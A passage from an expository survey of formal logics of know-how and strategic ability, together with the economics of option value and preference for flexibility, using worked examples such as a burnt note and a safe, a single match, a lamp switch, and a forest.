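Some logicians treat "knows how" as a single operator instead of combining "knows" and "can". In Wang's logic, $Kh(\psi,\varphi)$ means that the agent knows how to achieve $\varphi$ given $\psi$. This is true when there is a single sequence of actions that the agent can always complete, starting from any state where $\psi$ holds, and that always ends in a state where $\varphi$ holds. In one of Wang's examples, a doctor has two treatments for the same symptom, each of which works for a different cause. The doctor knows how to cure the patient given the cause, but not given only the symptom, because no single treatment works for both causes.

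$Kh(\psi,\varphi)$ is true either in every state of the model or in none, so no action within the model can make it false. This means the operator cannot by itself test for lost options. In ordinary speech, a cook who throws away the last of the sugar still knows how to bake a cake, given the ingredients, but the cook has lost the option of baking one. Wang suggests a version that depends on the state, which also requires the agent to know that $\psi$ currently holds. That version becomes false when the cook throws away the sugar.

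Li and Wang (2016), in *Achieving while maintaining*, add a condition that must hold while the agent pursues its goal, such as not breaking the law while getting rich. Their operator $Khm(\psi,\chi,\varphi)$ requires a plan that leads from $\psi$ to $\varphi$ and keeps $\chi$ true at every state in between. $\chi$ need not hold at the start or the end, so an agent that joins two such plans must also make sure that $\chi$ holds where they meet.

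This is close to what an agent needs to pursue one goal without losing the means to another. The cook could look for a way to make dinner that keeps sugar in the house throughout. But the condition has to be a fact that can change from state to state, such as the presence of sugar. "The cook still knows how to bake, given sugar" never changes, so it would not constrain the plan.

In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017) define an operator $Kh\,\varphi$ that depends on what the agent currently knows and allows it to act on what it learns. The agent needs a uniform strategy for which every possible run terminates with the agent knowing that $\varphi$ holds. In their example, a doctor wants to relieve a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Pills are certain to work if there is no allergy, and surgery if there is one. The doctor knows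 how to cure the pain if a test for the allergy is available, but otherwise knows only that some treatment would work.

Under this definition, an agent already knows how to reach a goal if it knows how to get into a position where it will know how to reach it. That suits a criterion for lost options, since a doctor who can order the allergy test has not lost the option of a cure. Fervari and colleagues note that the definition doesn't suit every kind of know-how. For example, someone who knows how to sign up for an excellent swimming course does not yet know how to swim.

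This operator gives a different result from $Can$ for the tree. Each time the agent looks and sees the tree standing, any number of strokes may remain as far as it knows, so repeating "look, chop" forever counts as a possible run. No actual tree would produce that run, but the definition is based on what the agent considers possible at each step, so it implies that the agent doesn't know how to fell the tree. The two definitions agree if the agent knows an upper limit on the number of strokes needed and counts its strokes.

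No logic in this family yet does everything an option-preserving agent would need. To protect one option while pursuing another, an agent needs a logic that depends on the current state and includes conditions on what happens along the way. Of the five logics compared in *Bisimulations for Knowing How Logics* (Fervari, Velázquez-Quesada and Wang, 2021), only one includes such conditions, and it does not depend on the current state.

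### Two options, and a choice between them

An agent may know how to achieve $p$ and how to achieve $q$ without knowing how to achieve both, because the two goals may require different plans. For example, someone may know how to get drunk and how to drive, but not how to drive when drunk.

A test that checks each option separately can miss the loss of a combination of options. Suppose a cook has two eggs, and needs one for tonight's omelette and one for tomorrow's cake. If the cook drops an egg, they can still make either dish, but not both. To detect this loss, the test has to treat "omelette tonight and cake tomorrow" as a goal in its own right, and an agent with $n$ separate goals has up to $2^n-1$ such combinations to consider.

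A single achievable goal is also not yet a choice. By the definition of $Can$, an agent can achieve anything it already knows to be true, including what it is powerless to change. After the fire, the agent "can" bring it about that the note is ash. To have a real choice about whether $p$ holds at a certain time, the agent must be able to bring about either result:

$$Can(p,s)\wedge Can(\neg p,s).$$

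An agent that sees a lamp and controls its switch knows how to make sure the lamp is on a minute from now, and how to make sure it is off. A blind agent that doesn't know whether the lamp is on can't knowingly do either, although it can choose whether the lamp changes. In a later version of the example, Herzig and Troquard let the blind agent touch the bulb to find out whether it is lit, which gives it the choice it lacked.

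Herzig and Troquard also mention a "deliberative" notion of agency, on which someone brings about a result only if it was not already settled. This excludes inevitable results, but it does not require that the agent could have chosen the opposite, since a result may be unsettled merely because other people could prevent it.

### Herzig's criticisms

*Logics of knowledge and action* (Herzig, 2015) reviews the best-known logics in this field, finds problematic properties in each, and questions whether they are suitable for representing knowledge. Herzig's earlier lecture, *Logics for multi-agent systems* (2013), details several of these problems.

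Adding a knowledge operator to a logic of strategies does not yield know-how. In such a logic, "the agent knows that it has a strategy for opening the safe" can be true of an agent that does not know the code. Herzig's remedy is to name the action in the formula, so that it means "the agent knows that it can open the safe by dialling 1234". The same problem arises with speech. Suppose that one of two card players, B and C, holds the ace of spades and the other holds the ace of clubs. A speaker knows this, but not who has which, and wants to let B know that both aces are in play without letting C know. If B has the spade, the speaker can announce "if the ace of spades is in play, so is the ace of clubs", which tells C nothing new. If B has the club, the converse works. The speaker knows that a suitable announcement exists, but not which one it is.

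Herzig also objects that an agent in these logics can drop its strategy at any moment, so someone may have a strategy for staying married forever and still always be able to divorce. This objection matters most for options that remain after an agent commits itself.

The criticism most damaging to Proposition 5 concerns negative introspection. Suppose an agent is convinced it knows that the code is 482, but the code is 428. Nobody can know something false, so the agent doesn't know that the code is 482. By negative introspection, it knows that it doesn't know this, and therefore believes that it doesn't. But it also believes that it does know, so its beliefs are contradictory. A logic with consistent beliefs and negative introspection therefore rules out agents that wrongly believe they know something, and such agents are common.

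Lespérance and colleagues avoid the contradiction because their conditions on $Know$ do not require that what the agent knows is true. The drawback is that the mistaken agent counts as able to open the safe. It has a strategy, "dial 482", that it "knows" will work, so by the $Can$ test it keeps the option until the safe locks.

### Gaining and losing know-how

An agent's know-how can change even when nothing else does. Fervari, Velázquez-Quesada and Wang hold that learning should be represented as a change to their models, since these describe what the agent is able to do. *Uncertainty-Based Semantics for Multi-Agent Knowing How Logics* (2021) offers one way to do this for agents that cannot tell some of their plans apart. These agents learn how to do something by becoming able to distinguish those plans.

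*Epistemic Skills* (2025) also covers the loss of knowledge. In its logic, what an agent knows depends on its skills. A fact is knowable if the agent could come to know it by gaining skills, and forgettable if the agent could stop knowing it by losing them. The paper also connects know-how with knowledge of a particular thing, such as which code opens the safe, as distinct from knowledge that some code does. These ideas can describe an option that is at risk because the agent could forget the code, even if nobody touches the safe or the note.

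A group can lose an option that none of its members had individually. *The Model Checking Problem for Distributed Knowing How is $\Delta^p_2$-Complete* (2026) studies a logic, introduced by Liu and Wang in 2025, of what a group knows how to do when its members pool their knowledge. Suppose a safe has a three-digit code, and one person knows the first digit while another knows the other two. Neither can open the safe alone, but they can open it together. If either forgets their part of the code, the pair loses that option.

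### Only the unread note is a clear loss

Before the agent burns the note, it can open the safe tomorrow, because it knows that reading the note and then dialling the code will work. If it burns the note unread, a thousand codes remain possible and it has only one try. Every strategy then fails in at least 999 of the thousand situations, so $Can$ no longer holds and burning the note has foreclosed the option.

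Reading the note and then burning it passes the test. In the model of Lespérance and colleagues, an ordinary action such as burning something changes the agent's knowledge only by adding the fact that it has performed the action, so the agent still knows whatever it knew about the code. The model thus assumes perfect memory, as if $m$, the probability of remembering the code, were 1.

The models of Fervari, Herzig and colleagues do not require perfect memory, so they can include a night after which the agent may have forgotten the code. But a strategy then has to succeed whether or not the agent remembers, and no strategy succeeds if the agent has forgotten. Reading and then burning therefore fails for any $m$ below 1, whether the agent has a 99 percent chance of remembering the code or is certain to forget it.

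## Options that remain after the agent commits to a strategy

In Herzig's example, a married agent has a strategy for staying married forever but can also divorce at any time. It cannot do both, so once it adopts the strategy, divorce remains an option only if the agent may drop that strategy. More generally, an agent that knows how to reach either of two goals can lose the option of reaching one just by committing to a strategy for the other.

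Several logics treat action as ruling out possibilities. In *Reasoning about Choice*, van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge describe a choice as a constraint on behaviour. For example, someone who chooses to work on a paper tonight rules out going to a party or to the cinema. On this view, every genuine choice rules out some options, and what matters is which outcomes remain possible while the agent follows its plan.

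### Histories and settled matters

The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, makes precise which options remain after an agent commits to a strategy. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap, 1991) models time as a tree of moments. Each moment has a single past, but the tree may branch after it, because the future is open. A history is one complete path through the tree.

At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping sets. By acting, the agent picks one set, and chance and other agents determine which history in that set comes about. Van der Hoek and colleagues quote an example from a book by Belnap, Perloff and Xu. When Jones butters his toast, he restricts the future to histories in which he butters it, but those histories still differ in many other ways.

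Let $H_m$ be the set of histories through moment $m$, and let $K\subseteq H_m$ be the set that the agent picks. An outcome is open at $m$ if it occurs on some history in $H_m$ but not on all of them, and settled if it occurs on all of them. In these terms, the choice forecloses an outcome $o$ when

$$o\text{ occurs on some }h\in H_m\quad\text{and}\quad o\text{ occurs on no }h\in K.$$

Belnap uses the same tree to define what an agent brings about. An agent sees to it that $Q$ if one of its earlier choices guaranteed that $Q$ would be true now, and $Q$ might have been false now had it chosen differently. For example, an agent that burns a note sees to it that the note is ash, but not that the sun has set, because the sun would have set anyway.

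Belnap also requires that no agent can choose between two histories before they divide. If two histories are identical until tomorrow, when an agent opens a safe in one and leaves it shut in the other, nothing the agent does tonight can select one of them. Merely resolving to open the safe therefore rules out neither history. To rule out leaving the safe shut, the agent has to do something tonight that affects what happens tomorrow, such as setting a machine to turn the dial.

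### "The agent has a strategy to ensure"

Stit in this form deals with single choices, whereas alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) deals with whole strategies. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, models a system as a game in which every player makes a move at each step, and the moves together determine the next state. The formula $\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\psi$ means that player $a$ has a strategy that makes $\psi$ true whatever the other players do. In $\psi$, $\mathsf X$ stands for "at the next step", $\mathsf F$ for "at some point" and $\mathsf G$ for "always, from now on".

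One of their examples is already about keeping two options. In a computer with several processors, a processor $a$ should never reach a state in which something permanently blocks its access to a memory cell. Alur and colleagues require that, in every state the system can reach,

$$\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf F\,read\;\wedge\;\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf F\,write.$$

An older logic without strategies could express only that $a$ can read and write if all the processors cooperate. The ATL formula is stronger because it requires that $a$ can do so even if the other processors try to prevent it.

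This requirement covers every state, however $a$ behaves. A planning agent needs something slightly different, namely a way of acting that keeps both options open. For an arbitrary fact $p$, the formula is

$$\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf G\big(\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf X\,p\;\wedge\;\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf X\,\neg p\big).$$

In words, the agent can act so that, at every moment, it is able to make $p$ true at the next step and also able to make it false. The outer $\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle$ selects one strategy and the inner ones select others. The formula does not specify whether the agent is still following the first strategy when it tries out the second, so it is ambiguous, even though it appears to express exactly what an option-preserving agent wants.

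### One match, two answers

Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, show the ambiguity with a model that has one agent and three states. They use it to describe access to a shared resource, but it also describes a person with a single match. The match is unused, burning or burnt out. While it is unused, the person can wait, which leaves it unused, or strike it, which sets it burning. A burning match burns out at the next step and stays burnt out. Let $p$ be "the match is burning".

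In standard ATL, the formula is true while the match is unused, because the person has a strategy that satisfies it, which is to wait forever. At every moment the match is still unused, so the person could strike it or wait again. But someone who follows this strategy never lights the match. In Ågotnes and colleagues' own example, the agent can likewise ensure permanent access to the resource only by never accessing it.

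If strategies are irrevocable, the formula is false. An agent committed to waiting forever can no longer make $p$ true, and one committed to striking the match now can no longer make $p$ false at the next step.

The formal difference is small. Let $M$ be the model, and let $M\dagger f$ be the same model after deleting every action of the agent except those that its strategy $f$ prescribes. Both versions look for a strategy $f$ such that the part of the formula in brackets, call it $\varphi$, holds at every state $\lambda_i$ of every course of events $\lambda$ that is possible under $f$. They differ in the model in which they evaluate $\varphi$:

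$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Standard ATL:}\quad & M,\lambda_i\models\varphi\\
\text{Irrevocable strategies:}\quad & M\dagger f,\lambda_i\models\varphi
\end{aligned}$$

### What full commitment leaves

Ågotnes and colleagues prove that when strategies are irrevocable, an agent that has committed to one can ensure only what has become inevitable. After the commitment, "the agent can make $p$ true next" means that $p$ will be true next whatever anyone else does, and "the agent can make $p$ false next" means that $p$ will be false next. These cannot both hold, so the formula for keeping both options is false of every agent in every model.

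When a single agent in a deterministic world commits fully to a strategy, only one history remains possible. The agent can then do only what it actually does, a sense of "can" that McCarthy and Hayes dismissed as superfluous.

How much a commitment rules out also depends on whether the strategy may use the past. Suppose the person with the match wants to wait one step and then strike it. A strategy without memory prescribes one action for each state, so it must prescribe the same action at both steps, because the match is unused at both. Committing to such a strategy therefore rules out waiting first and striking later. If the strategy may depend on the past, the person can commit to "wait once, then strike". Ågotnes and colleagues point out that memory makes no such difference in standard ATL.

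They do not regard either reading as wrong. In standard ATL a strategy is like an intention, which the agent may abandon at the next choice. An irrevocable strategy suits an outside observer who knows everything the agent will do, or an agent that has given up control, as when an engineer builds a fixed controller into a machine. (Whether a rational agent should stick to a plan it would later prefer to drop is a separate question, known as the problem of resolute choice.) *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) includes each agent's current strategy in the state, and its language can express both readings.

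Each reading is misleading when applied to the wrong agent. If the machine's controller always waits, standard ATL still counts lighting the match as something the machine could do. If a person merely intends to wait, the irrevocable reading counts that option as lost, although the person could change their mind and light it.

### Commitments that leave room

Most commitments fall between these extremes. Van der Hoek and colleagues let an agent commit by deleting transitions from the model, as long as every state keeps at least one. In their example, a commuter can pick up a colleague or the boss on the way to work, or stop alone for a hot chocolate. After work he can go home or retire. He can first commit to never stopping alone, and later to always picking up the colleague.

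Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that commitments of this kind cannot create a possibility built only from statements about what happens on some path, or destroy a guarantee built only from statements about what happens on every path. If the commuter gives up the chocolate, he is guaranteed company but loses a possibility. Before he commits to going home every evening, every path leads him to a point where he could retire. After he commits, he no longer has that option.

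*Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2013) builds the same idea into a logic of strategies. A strategy may select a set of next states rather than a single one, and the agent can later refine it by adopting a second strategy that selects a smaller set. The two must be compatible, meaning that their sets always overlap. If they conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. A separate operator releases the agent from a strategy, so a formula shows whether the agent is refining its commitment or abandoning it.

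This allows a distinction between one-shot and sustainable capabilities, which neither version of ATL draws. An agent has a one-shot capability if it can bring something about once, at a time of its choosing. The capability is sustainable if the agent still has it after using it. In *A Logic with Revocable and Refinable Strategies*, Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil (2015) use the term "sustainable control" for an agent's ability to always decide whether a fact holds, even after it has already done so.

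Someone beside a lamp switch can commit to staying there, which leaves both "on" and "off" possible for the next minute. Each minute they can refine this commitment by selecting one of the two, and the next minute they can choose again. A similarly loose commitment doesn't help with the match. If it allows striking, one of the remaining histories leads to a burnt-out match, which nobody can light. If it rules out striking, the person cannot refine it into striking.

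| Can the agent always keep both $p$ and not-$p$ available? | Match | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ATL | Yes | Yes |
| Irrevocable strategies | No | No |
| Refinable strategies | No | Yes |

The last row distinguishes the two cases as most people would, but the result depends on how the modeller describes the choices. Chareton and colleagues prove that no agent has sustainable control in a deterministic model, where one choice from each agent fixes the next state. If the model lets the agent choose only "on" or "off", and not "stay by the switch", the agent lacks sustainable control of the lamp too.

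Sustainable control is also too strong a requirement for resources that are used up. A fire extinguisher works only once, but having the option to use it is valuable even if its owner never does. For such resources, the one-shot capability of standard ATL is the right one to preserve. An agent that will need an option repeatedly, such as access to a memory cell, should look for sustainable control.

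### Options that depend on other agents

Other agents can give an agent options as well as take them away. Alur and colleagues model a train at a railway crossing, where the train can ask to enter and a controller can grant the request, refuse it or delay. Until the controller grants the request, the train has no strategy that guarantees entry, because the controller may refuse forever. Once it has permission, the train can choose to enter or give the permission up. If it gives the permission up, it loses the guaranteed option of entering, although it can ask again.

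That result depends on what the model assumes about the controller. If the controller must eventually grant a request that the train keeps repeating, the train can guarantee its entry from the start by requesting permission until it succeeds. In that case, giving up its permission only delays its entry.

Sometimes only a group can remove an option. Van der Hoek and colleagues describe a server that passes a resource to either of two clients, which can use it, return it or hand it to each other. The server alone cannot guarantee that the second client never holds the resource, although it can ensure that the first client benefits from it first. Together, the server and the first client can exclude the second client permanently.

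In stit theory, one agent can take away another's later choices, but not a choice the other is making at the same moment. This is because Belnap requires every combination of choices that different agents could make at one moment to be compatible with at least one history.

An agent's options may also depend on what others have committed to. A passenger can be sure of crossing a river if the ferryman has committed to sailing every hour, but not if the ferryman might do anything. Standard ATL discards the ferryman's strategy when evaluating what the passenger can do, while logics with strategy contexts keep it in force. *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025) uses such a logic with an operator that deletes selected players' strategies, so a formula can express what the passenger would lose if the ferryman's commitment lapsed.

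### Granting and revoking abilities

In all these logics, the rules of the game stay the same while the agents play. But a landlord may change the locks, or a software update may remove a function. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2026) calls for logics that can express what agents will be able to do after such a change. It describes some existing steps in this direction, including logics in which a "Demon" disables transitions and an "Angel" restores them. *Dictatorial Dynamic Coalition Logic*, by Galimullin and Ågotnes, takes another early step with operators that give a single agent the power to force outcomes alone, or take that power away.

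Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, extend ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. An update can apply only in states that meet some condition, such as those in which a building is closed. If $[r]$ stands for "after revocation $r$", the revocation forecloses agent $a$'s option of reaching $\varphi$ when

$$\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf F\,\varphi\;\wedge\;[r]\,\neg\langle\!\langle a\rangle\!\rangle\mathsf F\,\varphi.$$

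This test has the same form as the earlier ones, except that the model changes instead of the state. An irrevocable commitment is a special case, because the agent in effect revokes all its own actions that its strategy doesn't prescribe.

The number of actions available to an agent is a poor guide to its options, because granting actions can also remove options. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* gives the example of a contract, run by a computer program, under which Anna and Brita exchange assets. In the original version, Anna can ensure that once both have deposited their assets, the exchange eventually takes place, whatever Brita does. An upgrade then allows either party to reject the exchange. Anna gains an action, but she can no longer guarantee the exchange, because Brita may reject it.

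The same paper proposes logics for determining whether any permitted update would lead to an unwanted result. An agent could use such a logic to check whether an option would remain available after every change that others are entitled to make, which no test on a fixed model can establish.

### All three plans pass

In the safe example, all three plans preserve the option of opening the safe under standard ATL with perfect information. Suppose the code is 482. After either fire, the agent can still open the safe with the strategy "dial 482" or keep it shut with the strategy "leave the dial alone". As in the test for dead ends, it makes no difference whether the agent knows the code. This would matter only if the logic required a uniform strategy that the agent knows will work.

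If the agent's strategy is irrevocable, the fire makes no difference either. An agent that has committed to never touching the dial cannot open the safe, even with the note in its pocket. If it has committed only for tonight, it still has both options tomorrow, whichever plan it follows.

Adding revocations does not change the conclusion, because burning the note takes no action away from the agent. The extended logic of Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann also covers what agents know about the actions they need, and burning the note unread is a loss to the agent only when that knowledge is considered.

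## Options as a menu kept for wants not yet known

An agent that knew today exactly what it would want tomorrow would lose nothing by giving up every option except the one it was going to take. Economists attribute the value of the other options to agents' lack of this knowledge. Someone who packs both a raincoat and a swimsuit will probably use only one, but does not yet know which.

In economics, a menu is the set of alternatives from which an agent will later choose, and an action that removes one of them shortens the menu. Planners and logicians ask whether an option is gone, while economists mostly ask how much worse the shorter menu is, if it is worse at all.

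### Two axioms about menus

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, asked what a ranking of menus reveals about the agent. Write $A\succeq B$ when the agent ranks menu $A$ at least as high as menu $B$, and $A\sim B$ when it ranks them equally. For a complete and consistent ranking of menus drawn from finitely many alternatives, the two main axioms are

$$B\subseteq A\;\Rightarrow\;A\succeq B,\qquad\qquad A\sim A\cup B\;\Rightarrow\;A\cup C\sim A\cup B\cup C.$$

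The first axiom, preference for flexibility, is that a menu is at least as good as any menu contained in it. This excludes people who prefer a smaller menu because it spares them temptation. Under the second axiom, if adding $B$ to a menu brings no benefit, adding $B$ to any larger menu that contains the original brings none either.

Kreps proved that an agent whose ranking satisfies these axioms behaves as if it were uncertain about its future tastes. It ranks menus by

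$$V(A)=\sum_{s}\max_{b\in A}U(b,s),$$

where $s$ runs over the tastes the agent may turn out to have and $U(b,s)$ measures how much it would like $b$ under taste $s$. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the formula with someone who must decide now on the menu for a dinner several months away. By the time of the dinner the diner will know their taste and pick the best item for it. A menu is therefore worth the sum, over possible tastes, of its best item under each.

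Suppose there are three dishes, and the diner may turn out to be hungry or unwell.

| | Hungry | Unwell |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 4 | 0 |
| Soup | 1 | 3 |
| Bread | 2 | 2 |

The menu of curry and bread is worth $4+2=6$, and the menu of soup and bread is worth $2+3=5$. Their union is worth $4+3=7$, more than either. This could not happen if the diner knew their taste in advance. A diner sure to be hungry would value the union at 4, the same as the menu of curry and bread. According to Dekel and colleagues, Kreps's central idea is that wanting flexibility reveals that the agent is uncertain about its later preferences.

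Valuing options one at a time can be misleading. Adding bread to a menu of curry alone raises the menu's value from 4 to 6. Adding it to a menu of curry and soup doesn't change the value, and by the second axiom no further dish could then make the bread useful. So whether the diner loses anything by throwing out the bread depends on what else is in the kitchen.

### What a ranking of menus leaves hidden

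Quite different expectations about future tastes can produce the same ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues consider an agent that chooses among menus drawn from three items and prefers longer menus to shorter ones. They give two sets of three tastes, each of which would produce this ranking.

| | Utilities under the first set of tastes | Utilities under the second set |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
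| Item 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Item 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three items are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Yet the two sets have no taste in common, because every taste in the first leaves the agent indifferent between two of the items and none in the second does.

Dekel and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. For example, a menu might offer item 1 or a coin toss between items 2 and 3. Adding a coin toss between items 1 and 2 leaves the menu's value at 5 under the first set of tastes but raises it from 4.5 to 5 under the second. If the agent's later preferences among lotteries follow expected utility, such comparisons identify its possible tastes.

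Probabilities are also hard to recover, because doubling the utilities under one taste has the same effect on $V$ as making that taste twice as likely. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind therefore cannot separate what the agent may want from how likely it thinks each want is. Sadowski addresses this by letting the ranking of menus vary with external circumstances.

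An agent may also know what it wants but keep other options because some could disappear before it chooses. Barberà and Grodal, in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*, prove that this motive can explain any complete ranking of option sets that respects set inclusion. So a diner who insists on a long menu may be unsure what they will want, or may know what they want but be unsure whether the kitchen will still have it.

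Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that Kreps's first axiom, without the second, fits a more cautious agent, one that is extremely pessimistic about its own future tastes.

### Positions that are cheap to leave

Menus often come with prices. A homeowner can still move to another town, but only by selling the house. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, therefore order positions by what they leave reachable at each cost. Let $R_k(a)$ be the set of positions the agent can reach from $a$ at a cost of at most $k$. Position $a$ is at least as flexible as $a'$ if, for every $k$,

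$$R_k(a')\setminus\{a'\}\subseteq R_k(a).$$

The formula leaves out $a'$ itself because staying at $a'$ costs nothing. If $a'$ were included, a house would never count as less flexible than cash, since only someone who already has the house can have it at no cost.

Suppose an investor with cash can buy either a house or shares for a fee of 1, while a homeowner must pay 5 to return to cash and 6 to switch to shares. Cash is the more flexible position, whatever the limit on switching costs. Suppose also that one of the two assets will turn out to be worth 10 and the other nothing, with equal odds, and that the investor will receive a tip before the last chance to switch. Whether cash is also the better position depends on how much the investor expects to learn from the tip.

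| Chance that the tip is right | Worth of holding cash | Worth of holding the house |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 60% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 7 | 5 |
| 100% | 9 | 7 |

If the tip is useless, cash is the worse choice, because the investor pays the fee and gains nothing by waiting. As the tip improves, cash becomes the better choice. Its advantage stops growing once the tip reaches 80 percent, because from then on the homeowner also finds it worth paying to switch.

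Jones and Ostroy used this link between flexibility and expected information to build a simple theory of why people hold money. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that trading fees alone do not create the link. If the fee depends only on how much the investor buys or sells, and holdings are unlimited, expecting to learn more has no effect on today's portfolio. Money has an advantage in Jones and Ostroy's model because investors can hold only between zero and one unit of each other asset.

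### Waiting for news about a forest

A cleared forest cannot be restored quickly. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how this should affect a decision to develop land when nobody yet knows what the land is worth in its natural state. The economist Claude Henry independently asked the same question that year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version with two periods. If the owner leaves the forest standing now, they will learn its value $\theta$ before deciding again. Let $B(0,\theta)$ be the later benefit of preserving it and $B(1,\theta)$ the later benefit of clearing it. The option value of leaving it standing is

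$$E\big[\max\{B(0,\theta),B(1,\theta)\}\big]-\max\big\{E[B(0,\theta)],\,E[B(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

The first term is what the owner expects to get if they decide after the news, and the second is what they expect to get if they make the later decision in advance. The difference is never negative, because an owner who hears the news can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

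In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, an owner leaves a forest standing for now and chooses in the second period whether to preserve or clear it. Preserving it yields 320 in total if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it yields 140 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, an owner who will learn which is true before choosing expects $(320+140)/2=230$. An owner who won't learn this does best to preserve the forest, and expects $(320+60)/2=190$. The option value is the difference, 40.

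Economists also use "option value" for other things. The OECD distinguishes this quantity, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, from an older one that depends on people's attitudes to risk and can be negative. Investment theorists speak of the value of being able to postpone a project, and Fisher shows that this has the same formula as quasi-option value.

### What the note is worth

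In the burnt note example, the economic approach splits each plan's expected payoff into the value of tonight's warmth and the value of tomorrow's menu. As before, the safe's contents are worth 10 with probability 0.3, and $m$ is the agent's chance of remembering the code.

| Plan | Payoff tonight | Expected worth of tomorrow's menu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the note | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Burn it unread | 2 | 0.003 | about 2 |
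| Read it, then burn it | 2 | $3m+0.003(1-m)$ | about $2+3m$ |

Burning the note unread destroys almost all the value of tomorrow's menu, and the warmth does not make up for the loss. If the agent reads the note before burning it, the menu's value falls by about $3(1-m)$, where $m$ is the chance of remembering what the note said. With a 99 percent chance, the loss is 0.03, yet the plan fails the test for knowing how whenever $m$ is below 1. This $m$ works like the survival probabilities of Barberà and Grodal, since the agent is unsure whether the option will still be there.

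The 3 is the value of being able to open the safe. Arrow and Fisher's option value is a different quantity, and it is zero with these payoffs. Opening the safe never lowers the payoff, so an agent with the note could open it whether or not it needed the contents, and learning whether it needed them would not change what it did.

If opening the safe takes effort worth 2, the news matters. An agent that has kept the note and hears the news opens the safe only when it needs to, which is worth $0.3\times(10-2)=2.4$. Without the news, it would always open the safe, which is worth $3-2=1$. The option value is now the difference, 1.4. If the only alternative is to burn the note unread and gain 2, an agent that forgets it will learn more tomorrow values keeping the note at 1 and burns it. An agent that takes the news into account values keeping the note at 2.4 and keeps it.

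The news improves the agent's overall prospects by only $2.4-2=0.4$, rather than 1.4, because without it the agent would have burned the note and had 2 instead of 1. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes these two quantities, which the early literature tended to conflate.

### When learning favours commitment

It is tempting to conclude that an agent expecting to learn more should always keep more options open. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that this is not so, and gave a condition for when it is. Let $a$ be the size of today's act, $b$ tomorrow's act, $x$ the unknown fact and $U(x,a,b)$ the total payoff. If the agent's beliefs tomorrow are $p$, the most it can expect is

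$$j(a,p)=\max_b\sum_x p(x)\,U(x,a,b).$$

Better information always favours a larger $a$ exactly when the slope of $j$ with respect to $a$ is convex in $p$. This is because better information spreads out the agent's later beliefs, which raises the average of a convex function. $j$ itself is always convex in $p$, so expecting to learn more never makes an act worse. But its slope with respect to $a$, which determines which act gains most, can be convex or concave in $p$.

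In the models of Arrow and Fisher and of Henry, the total payoff is the sum of today's and tomorrow's, and earlier choices limit later ones only because the owner cannot undo clearing. The slope is then concave, and better information favours clearing less.

A factory gives the opposite result. Suppose a firm chooses the size of its plant now and hires workers later. With a plant of productivity $z$ and $b$ workers, each paid 1, it produces $z\sqrt b$. If it expects a price of $P$ when it hires, its maximum expected profit is $P^2z^2/4$. The price will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. A firm that must hire before it knows the price plans for the average price of 2 and expects $z^2$, while a firm that hires afterwards expects $(1+9)z^2/8=1.25z^2$. Expecting to learn the price raises the return on a bigger plant by a quarter, so the firm commits more capital, even if it can never take the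 plant down. Salanié and Treich prove that learning has this effect for two standard families of production function. They also confirm an earlier result that, in a simple model of pollution, a society that expects to learn how harmful its emissions are should emit more today.

Even the forest result depends on the assumption that an act cannot be undone. Salanié and Treich find that if undoing it is possible but costly, and the cost rises with how much is undone, the effect of learning depends on fine details of the cost function. They conclude that for most payoff functions, better information can shift today's act in either direction, depending on the agent's beliefs and the kind of information.

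They also dispute Jones and Ostroy's explanation that learning favours flexible acts because these leave the agent a wider range of cheap choices later. Their own analysis is that, in the cases with a definite answer, learning favours acts that make later mistakes more expensive. Building the bigger plant is one example, because a firm that hires for the wrong price loses more money there. A firm that knows it will be well informed can accept the larger losses because it won't make many mistakes.

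*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* supports the older view more. It reports that better information favours keeping options open in more cases than economists had recognised, including some in which today's act affects the benefits of tomorrow's. It also finds that the effect fails when people strongly prefer to spread benefits evenly over time, and that it holds whenever information is worth more to an agent in a more flexible position, as in the example of the cash and the house. An agent that cannot confirm this last condition for its own case has to work out the payoffs, because knowing that it will learn more is not enough to tell it whether to keep its options open.

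### Counting the options instead

All these calculations require some idea of what the agent may want. Counting options requires none. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave no other way to rank menus by the freedom they offer. The axioms are:

- Any two menus with a single item offer equal freedom.
- Two different items offer more freedom than one of them alone.
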